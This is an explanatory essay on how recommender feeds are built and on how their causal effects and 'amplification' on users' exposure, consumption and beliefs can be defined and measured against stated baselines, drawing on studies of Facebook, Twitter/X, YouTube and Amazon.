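# How far a recommender system's effects on what users see and believe can be attributed and controlled

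## What a recommender does and how its effects are measured

A content recommender is software that selects and orders items for someone who has not typed in a query. Social networks, news apps, music and video services, and online shops all run recommenders. Search engines do a related job, but they respond to a query, and their results vary much less from person to person (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). A recommender's operator is the company or other body that runs it and can change it. Much of the public argument about recommenders concerns their effects on what people see and believe. Any such effect involves a chain of events that starts well before the software runs and ends well after it.

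### From a pool of posts to a belief

Meta's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) explains Facebook's feed through a user called Juan. When Juan opens the app, more than 1,000 posts are candidates for his feed: new ones, ones he didn't scroll down to last time, and ones he has seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. The posts come from his friends and the Pages and groups he follows, not from the recommender. If there was an election yesterday, many of them will be about it however they are ranked. Moderation has already removed posts that break the platform's rules.

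Over a longer period, the recommender does affect this stage. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes users, recommender and creators as one loop, in which creators gradually shift towards the formats and topics that get engagement (clicks, likes, shares, watch time and other behaviour that an operator treats as a sign of value).

The recommender makes a slate from the pool. A slate is the ordered set of items for one user at one moment. The policy is the rule that turns Juan's data and the available posts into slates. The software largely determines the result at this link, though Juan can influence it. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the company's public description of the ranking as of June 2026, lists his options: hiding a post, snoozing a friend, naming favourites, or switching to a tab that puts the newest posts first.

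Exposure is what appears on Juan's screen, and that depends on how far he scrolls. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, followed 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, and found that they viewed 158 posts a day on average. The median was 94, so some very heavy users pull the average up. About 32% of the posts concerned politics or social issues. (The researchers had screened out people with almost no politics in their feeds and told participants to use X daily, so a typical user may well see less of both.)

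Consumption is what the user then reads, watches or clicks. The user's tastes, friends' likes and events outside the platform all affect it. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a rise in the price of Bitcoin, which leads people to watch cryptocurrency videos regardless of what the platform recommends.

Belief comes last and is the outcome least directly tied to the slate, because television, arguments with his brother-in-law and three other apps can also influence what Juan believes. Strictly, the recommender's effect on his beliefs is only the part of them that would have been different under a different policy.

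### How a pipeline builds the slate

Most large recommenders go through similar stages. Meta has described Facebook's, and X released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and updated it in May.

A recommender first gathers candidates. An operator may hold billions of items, too many to score carefully at every visit, so a first pass that needs little computation cuts them to a few hundred or a few thousand. On Facebook, a lightweight model leaves about 500 posts from friends, Pages and groups. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a separate system that draws suggestions from public content. X (2026) says its feed takes candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole platform for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before.

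For that search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for every post. The software scores each post by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the lists had only two numbers, a user at (0.8, 0.1) and a post at (0.9, 0.2) would give a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A post at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.17, and the search would probably drop it.

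Some newer systems replace this search with a language model that generates a short code for the item the user is likely to want next. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys where operators have put these models. At Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest, the models supply candidates, typically between 100 and 1,500 per request, and a separate stage still ranks them. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, tried showing users its model's top choices directly. Time spent in the app rose by only 0.01% compared with the older pipeline, but by 0.54% when a second model chose among the generated candidates.

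Next the software predicts responses. X's ranking model takes the user's history and a candidate post and estimates the probability of fifteen behaviours. These include liking, replying to, reposting or lingering on the post and following its author, but also marking the post "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking the author. None of the fifteen predictions is about what the user will come to think. Facebook also predicts whether a user will scroll past a post, based partly on how often he has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the last seven days.

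The software then combines the predictions into one score per post:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here each $P$ is a predicted probability and each $w$ is a weight. On X, blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites a file in an older release of Twitter's code that gave a like half the weight of a retweet and a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. With those weights, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. A second post with a 30% chance of a like but only a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.15 + 0.054, or about 0.20, and ranks lower even though three times as many people would like it. An operator can change everyone's feed by editing one weight. In this example, cutting the reply weight from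 27 to 10 would put the second post ahead, with a score of 0.17 against 0.15.

Platforms apply a few final rules to the sorted list before it becomes the slate. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one in the list, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and removes spam, violent material and deleted posts. Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row. A post's place therefore depends partly on which other posts are around it.

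Juan's responses then become training data. Cheng and colleagues note that operators retrain their models daily or even hourly. The log reflects both Juan's tastes and the policy that chose what to show him. A missing click may mean that he wasn't interested in a post or that he was never shown it. Posts near the top also get attention because of their position. De Pasquale and colleagues call these effects exposure bias and position bias, and both affect the next round of predictions.

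### What it takes to call something an effect

Suppose Juan watches 30 minutes of political video this week and would have watched 22 minutes under a different policy. The recommender's effect, relative to that policy, is the difference of 8 minutes. The 22 minutes is the counterfactual, which nobody observes because Juan lives through the week only once. Any figure for an effect needs a stated baseline policy, and so does any figure for amplification, the extra exposure an item gets under one policy rather than another.

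Comparing users who saw many political posts with users who saw few can misstate the posts' effect because of confounding, which arises when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with champagne. In its example, people who drink more champagne live longer because they are richer, and the relation reverses among people of equal income. Confounding is worse in feeds because recommenders are designed to infer the third factor, in this case users' interest in politics, and select posts based on it. Suppose keen followers of politics read ten political articles a week whatever their feed contains, and everyone else reads two. A recommender that has learned to tell the two groups apart will show political posts to the keen followers. The comparison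 then gives an effect of eight articles a week when the true effect is zero.

An operator is in principle safe from this, since it holds all the data that went into each recommendation. Merkov and colleagues show how engineers lose that protection in practice. A team lets a policy use some fact about users, later drops that fact from the model, and trains the new model on the log that the earlier policy produced. In their simulation, the click rate falls the next day and recovers only once the log no longer contains the earlier policy's choices.

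A randomised experiment deals with confounding by assigning users to policies at random. If 30% of users are keen on politics, two random groups of 500 will each contain 150 of them, give or take ten or so, and the same holds for every other trait, including those nobody recorded. Operators routinely run such experiments, which they call A/B tests. Outsiders usually can't, although some researchers have done so using browser extensions that reorder a feed before it appears on the screen. Even with randomisation, what treated users do can also affect users in the control group, as Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) stress in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*.

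Some participants also stop using the feed they were assigned. Suppose that, of 1,000 participants given a new feed, 600 keep it and change by 5 points on some scale, while 400 switch it off at once and don't change. An intention-to-treat estimate counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards, and comes to 3 points. Counting only the 600 would give 5 points, but people who keep the feed may differ from those who switch it off in ways that also affect the outcome, which would reintroduce confounding.

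Studies sometimes fall between the two. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They analysed 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed their browser extension, including only those who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. They found no sign that drop-out differed between the groups, which supports the comparison, but the result describes only people willing to keep such an extension. The average effect across everyone who installed it would probably be nearer zero, since someone who removes the extension after two days has seen little of the alternative ranking.

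That experiment measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other political side rather than disagreement about policy. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Some studies report the gap between respondents' ratings of their own party and the other party, so someone who rates them 75 and 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Others report only the rating of the other party, so a two-degree shift may not mean the same thing in both kinds of study.

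To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of it. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, a change of 2.5 degrees is 0.1 standard deviations. Results from the same experiment can seem negligible or substantial depending on how they are reported. Pooling all five rankings, Stray, Baker and their co-authors found that an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which in a bell-shaped distribution would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between the two thermometer ratings, one ingredient of that index, shrank by about 1.5 degrees. By their figures, the gap has been growing by 0.6 degrees a year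 for decades, so the reduction reversed about two and a half years of growth.

### Cause, measurement and steering

People who argue about recommenders often confuse three questions. The first is whether the recommender caused the effect at all, that is, whether Juan would feel differently about the other party if the policy had been different. This question has an answer even if nobody collects any data.

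Cheng and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the observed data. Suppose a platform shows political posts to every user who is keen on politics and to nobody else. The log would look the same whether the posts or the users' own interest caused all of the political reading, and more data of the same kind would not help. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations, but only if someone records the outcome. Operators log vast amounts of behaviour but survey only a very small fraction of users, so a change of belief may leave no usable trace, which engineers would call a problem of observability.

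Then there is the question of whether someone can steer the result. Cheng and colleagues define the steerability of consumption as

$$S(u, u') = \mathbb{E}[x \mid do(u')] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid do(u)]$$

where $x$ is consumption, $u$ and $u'$ are two possible actions by the platform, and "do" means that the platform sets the action, as opposed to an observer noticing that it occurred. If recommending ten cooking videos a week instead of two raises average viewing from 35 minutes to 50, the steerability between those two actions is 15 minutes. This is a modest notion. Controllability, in the engineer's sense of being able to bring a system to any state one likes, asks for far more, and someone may have a firm grip on one link of the chain and a weak grip on the next. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feeds of randomly chosen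 participants for a week. Exposure to such posts fell by 91% compared with the control group. Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 degrees out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval running from 0.15 to 4.06.

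## What counts as the recommender's action, and compared with what

Piccardi and colleagues made a specific change to participants' feeds by moving certain posts down. Public arguments about what Facebook or YouTube has done to its users are rarely that specific. "The algorithm did it" may refer to one post or to a decision a manager made years ago, and people who make the accusation usually don't say what users would have seen instead.

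### Item, slate, policy, objective

On the day after the election, 10 of the 40 posts in Juan's slate concern politics. The third post in the slate is from his cousin, who thinks the count was rigged. What did the recommender do?

Defined most narrowly, the recommender's action was to show Juan his cousin's post. The alternative is the same slate with the 41st candidate in place of that post. The two slates differ by one post in 40, and if the cousin repeats the claim at dinner on Sunday, Juan's beliefs may end up the same either way. A court deciding whether a platform spread a particular defamatory item uses this narrow definition.

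The recommender's action could also be showing him a whole slate, meaning a set of posts in a particular order. Posts compete for attention, so their effects don't add up. The cousin's claim may have less effect if a correction from the electoral commission appears right above it, so two people who saw the same post may have had quite different experiences. Nobody can compare all the possible slates one by one, because choosing and ordering 40 posts out of 1,000 allows more than $10^{119}$ arrangements.

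At the level of the policy, the software's action was to apply a rule that ranks posts high when they are likely to attract replies. Nobody singled out the cousin, since any post with the same predicted responses would have ranked in the same place. We compare this rule with another, perhaps the same formula with a lower weight on replies, across every user and every visit. Small differences add up, so two extra political posts per slate, at five slates a day, make 300 in a month. The cousin may also notice which of his posts get replies and write more like them, which a comparison of single posts would miss.

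The boundary of the recommender's policy isn't obvious. In *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich use "the algorithm" to mean the whole system, including the ranking model, account suggestions, search, content moderation and hand-written business rules. All of these influence whom a user follows, and the list of followed accounts feeds back into the ranking. That seems right as a description, but an experiment that changes only the ranking model measures only that model's contribution.

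Finally, the action could be the choice of objective, the quantity that engineers train the models to maximise. Somebody at the company chose engagement, and training then produced models that score the cousin's post highly, even if nobody intended or foresaw this. The alternative is to train the same models on a different objective, such as users' survey answers about which posts were worth their time.

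This choice came up in court in August 2026, when Judge Edward Davila denied requests from Meta, TikTok and Google to block parts of SB 976, a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. The companies had argued that their feeds were expressive, and so protected as speech, partly because employees had set the objective of maximising engagement. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Davila found this unpersuasive. In his view, the companies relied on predictions of what would keep a user engaged and made no judgement of their own about what was interesting. The causal question doesn't depend on the free-speech ruling, because replacing engagement with survey answers would change what people see whether or not the engagement objective is expressive.

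An effect measured at one level is little guide to the effects at other levels. Deleting the cousin's post might change nothing for Juan, while a different objective could change what he reads for a month. The useful level is usually the one at which somebody could have acted differently. A moderator can remove a post and an engineer can edit a weight, but replacing the objective probably takes a decision by senior management.

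### Defaults, notifications, omissions and mirrors

Setting the default feed is one of the operator's actions, though it hardly looks like recommending. Suppose 90 of every 100 teenagers keep the default feed and 10 switch to the other one. If the default is a ranked feed, 90 see the ranked feed; if it is chronological, 10 do. The choice of default therefore changes the number who see the ranked feed by 80 in every 100, even though all of them could switch. Comparing teenagers who picked one feed with those who picked the other wouldn't reveal this effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways that confound the comparison.

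Regulators have started to treat defaults as something a platform does. Meta's August 2026 settlement with a group of US states includes a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18, according to International Business Times UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. Teenagers can choose a non-algorithmic feed, and parents can make it the default.

The settlement also limits notifications during school hours. A notification puts an item in front of a user, as a slate does, but it also brings the user back to the app. Say Juan opens Facebook three times a day and sees 10 political posts in 40 each time. Two notifications then bring him back twice more, and he sees the same mix on each visit. His daily total rises from 30 political posts to 50, a 67% increase, but politics still makes up 25% of what he sees, so someone who measures only that percentage will report no change.

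Juan's slate left out at least 960 candidate posts, nearly all of them because they ranked too low. It would be odd to call this 960 separate actions. An omission becomes interesting when a specific alternative policy would have shown the post, and more so when the missing posts have something in common, such as the party they support. American law treats some omissions differently from others. According to The Next Web's *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, Davila accepted that moderation, which includes taking posts down, can be expressive, but not that personalisation can be. The distinction makes no difference to Juan's exposure, because he doesn't see the post whether a moderator deletes it or the software ranks it 900th.

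The mirror in that headline comes from Davila's description of a personalised feed as "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests. If that is all it is, one might think that the recommender has done nothing. But suppose a quarter of Juan's clicks go to politics, and the feed duly makes a quarter of his posts political, while the accounts he follows publish only 20% politics. The mirror then gives him 10 political posts in 40 where a chronological feed would have given him 8. The mirror also partly reflects earlier policies, which chose the posts he could click on. (The legal question remains open. The appeals court will probably hear arguments on SB 976 in spring 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026), and the same three companies sued in November over a newer law, AB 1709.)

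### Amplified compared with what

The recommender has to fill forty places on a screen. If it had not shown Juan 10 political posts, it might have shown him 8 and two more posts about football, or 14 political posts, or none. An action has an effect only relative to a particular alternative, whether the action is showing the cousin's post or choosing the objective.

The word "amplification" tends to hide the lack of a stated comparison. Daphne Keller, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), describes a popular argument that platforms aren't responsible for what their users say but are responsible for what they choose to amplify. The argument works only if amplifying a post differs from showing it. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, found that many definitions, including some in proposed laws, amount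 to showing an item. One bill referred to enhancing the prominence of some information "with respect to other information", which describes anything that appears in a feed, since attention is limited. They ask whether such a law would make a platform liable for merely failing to suppress an item.

Other definitions depend on whether the user asked for the item. These are hard to apply because people use recommenders partly to avoid having to ask. A reader may value a news app because it finds stories he didn't know existed, and a judge would struggle to say which of them he had requested.

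That leaves amplification as a comparison. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping algorithmic amplification* (2025) still calls the concept poorly defined across academia, civil society and industry, but the arithmetic is simple once the baseline is fixed:

$$A = \frac{\text{exposure under the policy}}{\text{exposure under the baseline}} - 1$$

Juan's feed contains 40 posts, 10 of them political. Suppose a chronological feed would have contained 8 political posts, a popularity ranking 14 and a random draw from the platform 4. Amplification is then +25% against the chronological feed, −29% against the popularity ranking and +150% against the random draw. Someone can quote the +150% to show that feeds push politics, or the −29% to show the reverse, without making a mistake.

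The formula works poorly when either the policy or the baseline never shows a post. A post that the policy withholds and the baseline shows has an amplification of −100%, whether it lost one view or a million. If the baseline would never show the post, its amplification is undefined because the calculation divides by zero.

*Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) says that an amplification figure needs a definition of the content as well as a baseline. If a stricter coder excludes two of Juan's ten political posts because they only joke about a candidate's hair, and the chronological count stays at 8, the +25% becomes zero. The paper proposes counting impressions (how often users see an item) instead of likes or shares, because users have little control over which posts appear. It also calls for a time horizon, because users in some experiments have taken three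 to six months to adapt.

Their hardest requirement is to separate the algorithm's contribution from that of human behaviour. They define relative algorithmic amplification as the change in distribution under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. This isolates the algorithm's contribution but excludes some of what people worry about. If the cousin starts writing angrier posts because angry posts do well, the measure leaves that out because it is a change in behaviour.

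### What each baseline holds fixed

The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which keeps the user's list of followed accounts and everything those accounts post, and replaces only the selection and the order. But a news outlet that posts 60 times a day gets 60 times as many chances to appear as a friend who posts once a day. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani point out that chronological order also has no defence against spam. A chronological feed can also contain a higher proportion of borderline material than a ranked one. Building one still requires judgement about whether to include posts from groups or posts that a friend has commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload in order of arrival would be useless.

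The list of followed accounts is a less visible problem, because past recommendations helped create it. Lum and Lazovich built a simulation of 100 accounts with statistically identical interests to show how much this can matter. In each round, every account posts a number drawn from the same bell curve, and the software shows each user the posts closest to his own, with a fixed boost for a favoured group. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared the favoured group's exposure in the ranked feed with its exposure in a chronological feed.

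Lum and Lazovich found no amplification, however large the boost. The favoured accounts had gained so many followers that the chronological feed showed them just as often. If the earlier rounds had been fair, the same comparison would have shown that a large boost gave the favoured accounts about four times as much exposure as the chronological feed did. Real people don't follow accounts at random, and Lum and Lazovich kept the simulation crude on purpose so that they knew what a neutral past would look like. Still, the simulation shows that a chronological baseline can miss favouritism completely.

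A popularity ranking draws on the same catalogue without using what the operator knows about each person, so everyone gets the same list, except that items they have already seen are removed. It is a good baseline for judging what personalisation adds, but it favours majority tastes and whatever earlier policies made popular. "Popular" can mean the highest average rating or the largest number of readers, and the two definitions can produce very different lists.

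With a random draw, only the pool of posts stays fixed, and the result depends on how one defines that pool. If 10% of all posts on the platform are political but 20% of posts by Juan's friends are, a draw of 40 contains on average 4 political posts when the pool is the whole platform and 8 when it is his friends' posts. An account that publishes a thousand copies of the same advertisement has a thousand entries in the pool. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) uses what amounts to a random draw from friends' tweets. It calculates the share of all friends' tweets that reached a participant's screen and compares each group of friends with that share. If friends published 1,000 tweets and 100 appeared, the expected rate is 10%. A party whose politicians published 80 of those tweets should then have 8 on the screen, and if it has 12, its amplification is +50%. This baseline,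 which the paper calls neutral, favors accounts that post often, as a chronological feed does.

Operators mostly compare a new policy with the previous version. Since almost nothing else differs between the two, this is the best way to find out what the change did. But it can't reveal a slant that both versions share. Small changes can also add up. If 20 successive updates each raise the exposure of political posts by 5%, the total increase is 165%, though no single test has shown more than 5%.

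The baseline that sounds most natural is no recommender at all, but it is also the hardest to specify. With the same tastes and no recommendations, Juan might search, rely on subscriptions, go to other websites, or put the phone down. Nobody observes which he would do, so researchers have to model it, and the result depends heavily on the model.

### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the old reverse-chronological timeline and maintained this baseline for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to a random 4% that had the ranked timeline. The study covered tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020 by 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries.

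They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For a set of tweets $T$ on day $d$, their measure is

$$a_d(T) = \left(\frac{N_{\text{ranked}} + 1}{4N_{\text{chron}} + 4} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

where each $N$ is the number of distinct users in that group who saw at least one of the tweets that day. The factor of 4 corrects for the different sizes of the groups, and the added constants prevent division by zero. If 10,000 users in the chronological group and 60,000 in the ranked group saw a tweet by some party, its amplification was 50%.

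Ranking increased the reach of every party's tweets, in some cases by more than 200%. The main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing party in Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, France and Spain, but not in Germany. The gap was widest in Canada (43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives) and the United Kingdom (112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives). Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

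When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party. This can be true even if amplification differs between parties as a whole, because parties' audiences overlap to different degrees. Suppose there are two parties with two politicians each, and equally many users on the chronological and ranked timelines. Every politician reaches 100 people on the chronological timeline and 200 on the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. In the first party, both politicians reach the same people as each other on each timeline, so the party's combined reach also goes from 100 to 200. In the second, they reach the same 100 people on the chronological timeline but two separate groups of 200 on the ranked one, so combined reach goes from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. The ranking therefore favours the second party if the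 measure is how many people hear from a party at all, but not if it is how the party's typical politician does.

Reach also differs from the number of posts shown. Suppose a chronological timeline shows five of a party's tweets to each of 40 people, and a ranked timeline shows two to each of 60 people. Reach rises by 50%, but impressions fall by 40%, from 200 to 120. The Canadian and British percentages measure reach, so they can't be compared with a figure like Juan's +25%, which counts places in a slate.

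The control group still received recommendations through personalised notifications, search results, suggestions of accounts to follow and an "Explore" page, and its members saw what users with ranked timelines had retweeted. Users in the ranked group could switch the phone app to show the latest tweets first, though the setting went back to ranking after a period of inactivity, and the researchers still counted them in that group. The experiment therefore compared two defaults for one part of the product. Huszár and colleagues think that contact between the groups made their figures too low. The figures also come from one period, and engineers kept changing the ranking, partly in response to this experiment. Twitter has since changed its owner, name and code.

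A later Twitter study used the same kind of baseline but measured amplification differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the tweets in people's engagement-based timelines with those in their chronological ones. The engagement-based tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. "Amplified" here refers to the average tone of the tweets, not to the exposure of a fixed set of them.

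For individual accounts, the paper's 2023 version subtracts appearances in chronological timelines from appearances in engagement-based ones. Elon Musk had by far the largest difference. An account that goes from 1,000 chronological appearances to 1,500 engagement-based ones gains 500, and one that goes from 1 to 3 gains 2. In percentage terms, the increases are 50% and 200%. Subtraction shows which accounts received most of the extra exposure, and accounts that already appear often will tend to dominate the list.

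### The amplification paradox

Studies of YouTube seemed for some time to contradict each other. In some audits, bots that click on whatever the site recommends end up with increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. Studies of real people's browsing find that the recommender isn't the main driver of attention to such videos, and that viewers often arrive from other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) reconciled these findings with a model in which the algorithm favours extreme content without driving its consumption.

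The model has 600 users spread across the political spectrum and 600 items in five topics: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Each item has a utility for each user, meaning a number for how much that user likes it. Centrist items appeal to many people, while the appeal of far-left and far-right items is concentrated among a few. The recommender knows none of this. It sees only what people have consumed, finds the 10 users whose histories most resemble a given user's, and scores every item by

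$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k} \cos(s_i, s_k)\, s_{kj}}{\sum_{k} \cos(s_i, s_k)}$$

The sum runs over those 10 neighbours. $s_{kj}$ is 1 if neighbour $k$ has consumed item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the cosine measures how similar two histories are. If all 10 neighbours are equally similar to the user and three of them have watched a video, that video scores 0.3. The user gets 20 suggestions and picks one. This repeats 60 times on average.

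In the first simulation, users picked items at random, as a bot would. Wherever they started, they saw more and more far-left and far-right items. For users whose history began with one far-right video, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. In the second simulation, users picked items with probability proportional to utility. Centrists rarely saw or chose extreme items, and wherever users started, they consumed no more extreme content than their tastes alone would have led them to.

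That last comparison needs a baseline, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use a version of "no recommender". The relative utility of topic $q$ for user $i$ is

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in C} m_{ij}}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the utility of item $j$ and $C$ is the whole catalogue. This is the share of the topic in what the user would consume if he picked from the entire catalogue according to taste. If each of the 75 far-right items is worth 0.1 to a centrist and each of the other 525 items is worth 1, the far right's relative utility is 7.5 divided by 532.5, or 1.4%. A topic counts as amplified if the user consumes more of it than that.

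The utility-based and exposure-based definitions can give opposite results for the same feed. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, and therefore 12.5% of a random draw. If 17% of a user's recommendations are far right, the exposure-based amplification relative to that draw is +36%. But if the user is a keen follower of the far right, for whom the topic's relative utility is 30%, and he consumes it 17% of the time, then under the utility-based definition the recommender has deamplified it by 43%.

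There is a good case for the utility-based version. It attributes to the recommender only consumption beyond what the user would have chosen anyway, which is what most people mean when they say that YouTube radicalised someone. It also explains the paradox without reference to ideology. In the model, the paradox arises because few people like the content, so the same would happen with another niche topic, such as Japanese carpentry.

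It has serious problems as a measure for real platforms. In the model, the researchers set the utilities themselves, but on YouTube they would have to infer them from behaviour that the recommender has already influenced. The baseline also assumes that tastes don't change. Suppose recommendations gradually raise a viewer's taste for far-right videos from 5% to 20%, and his consumption rises in step. At every moment he consumes what his tastes imply, so measured amplification stays at zero even though his consumption has quadrupled. The follower lists in Lum and Lazovich's simulation have the same problem, because there too the baseline already includes the recommender's effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest models with changing preferences as future work and call their own result something like an existence proof. It shows that a simple model can produce both findings, but they don't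 claim that YouTube works that way.

The definitions of amplification also aren't quite consistent. Under one, a topic is amplified if its share of a user's consumption exceeds its relative utility to that user. Under the other, it is amplified if people who attribute low utility to it systematically consume it. An enthusiast who would have watched 60% far-right videos on his own and now watches 90% meets the first definition but not the second, though someone worried about radicalisation would want to count his case as amplification.

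Exposure compared with a stated baseline is the better measure of what the recommender did. It doesn't require knowing anyone's tastes, and it includes posts that users saw but didn't click on, which may still affect them. It can't show that the recommender caused any consumption. The recommendations did move towards the extremes for the bots, but the bots chose items in a way that real users don't.

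### When the sign depends on the dataset

Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) provide a non-political test in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*. They matched 32,604 films from MovieLens, a film recommendation service, with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website where volunteers vote on whether a film contains blood, a dead parent and so on. A second dataset covers 306,111 works of fan fiction from Archive of Our Own. They compare recommendations with the user's own history. Amplification is the share of recommended items with a given warning, divided by the share of items in the history with that warning, minus one. If a quarter of the films someone liked contain blood, and 20 of the 100 films recommended to them do, amplification is −20%.

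The study tested three algorithms on each dataset for 1,000 random users: a random draw, a popularity ranking, and a personalised method that predicts a user's tastes from those of similar users. For films, the popularity ranking amplified warnings most, and the random draw gave people fewer warnings than their own histories contained. For fan fiction, the random draw amplified warnings most. A random draw can lower exposure to sensitive content on one site and raise it on another because its effect depends on how common the warnings are in the catalogue. On average, each warning applies to 3.5% of the films and 5.3% of the stories.

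Two details in the method affect how far to trust the signs. Where a user's history contained no item with a given warning, the researchers added an imaginary one to avoid dividing by zero. A user who has never watched a film with that warning and is recommended none therefore scores −100%, although nothing has changed. Films have 137 different warnings, many of them rare, so this must pull the averages down. The popularity ranking for films is also odd, because it sorts by average rating and, in the accuracy tests, was no better than a random draw at finding films people liked. Kovacs and colleagues attribute its high score to an association between warnings and popularity, but in their own test seven of the ten most common warnings were associated with lower ratings.

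The order of the three algorithms is probably more reliable than the sign of any one figure, because all three calculations include the imaginary items. The personalised method had the lowest amplification on both datasets and recommended fewer sensitive items than users' histories contained. Its amplification would also be negative with the random draw or the popularity ranking as the baseline. Few findings about amplification have been tested with that many comparisons, although Stray, Thorburn and Bengani recommend routinely comparing more than two algorithms.

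## Separating the recommender's effect on consumption from the user's own choice

Counting clicks on recommended items can overstate how much a recommender leads people to watch, because users might have chosen some of those items anyway. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) repeats 2013 figures that attribute 75% of films watched on Netflix and 35% of page views on Amazon to recommendations.

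Those percentages describe recommended consumption. The consumption that the recommender caused, meaning the part that would not have happened under a stated alternative, can be much smaller. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a hat recommended next to them. People who need gloves tend to need hats, so she might well have searched for one without the recommendation.

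### A hundred clicks and thirty views

Suppose a streaming service recommends a documentary about bees to 1,000 subscribers, and 100 of them click and watch it. Without the recommendation, 50 of the 100 would have searched for the documentary because they had read a review, and another 20 would have followed a link from a friend. The recommendation caused the other 30 views.

A randomised experiment can estimate how many views a recommendation causes, though it can't identify which viewers would not have watched otherwise. Suppose a service recommends a documentary to a random group of 1,000 users. Of these, 100 click the recommendation and watch, and another 30 ignore it and find the documentary by searching, which makes 130 viewers. The service withholds the recommendation from a second random group of 1,000, and about 100 of them watch. The recommendation therefore caused about 30 of the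 first group's views, or 23%, whereas counting clicks would credit it with 77%.

Click counts can also understate the recommender's effect. If someone notices the documentary on Monday and searches for it on Friday, the log shows only the search, although the recommendation may have caused the view. Extra views of the documentary can also replace views of other titles on the service. If a recommendation leads 30 more people to watch it, but 20 of them would otherwise have watched something else there, the service gains only 10 views in total.

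Sharma and colleagues estimated, without an experiment, what share of clicks on Amazon's recommendations the recommender caused. They searched nine months of browsing logs from 2.1 million users for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the product recommended beside them stayed flat. Suppose a page selling gloves recommends a hat, and normally gets 100 visits and 10 clicks through to the hat. A television programme then brings 1,000 extra visits to the page but only 30 extra clicks. The recommendation therefore produces about 3 clicks per 100 visits, and the other 7 of the usual 10 come from people who already wanted a hat.

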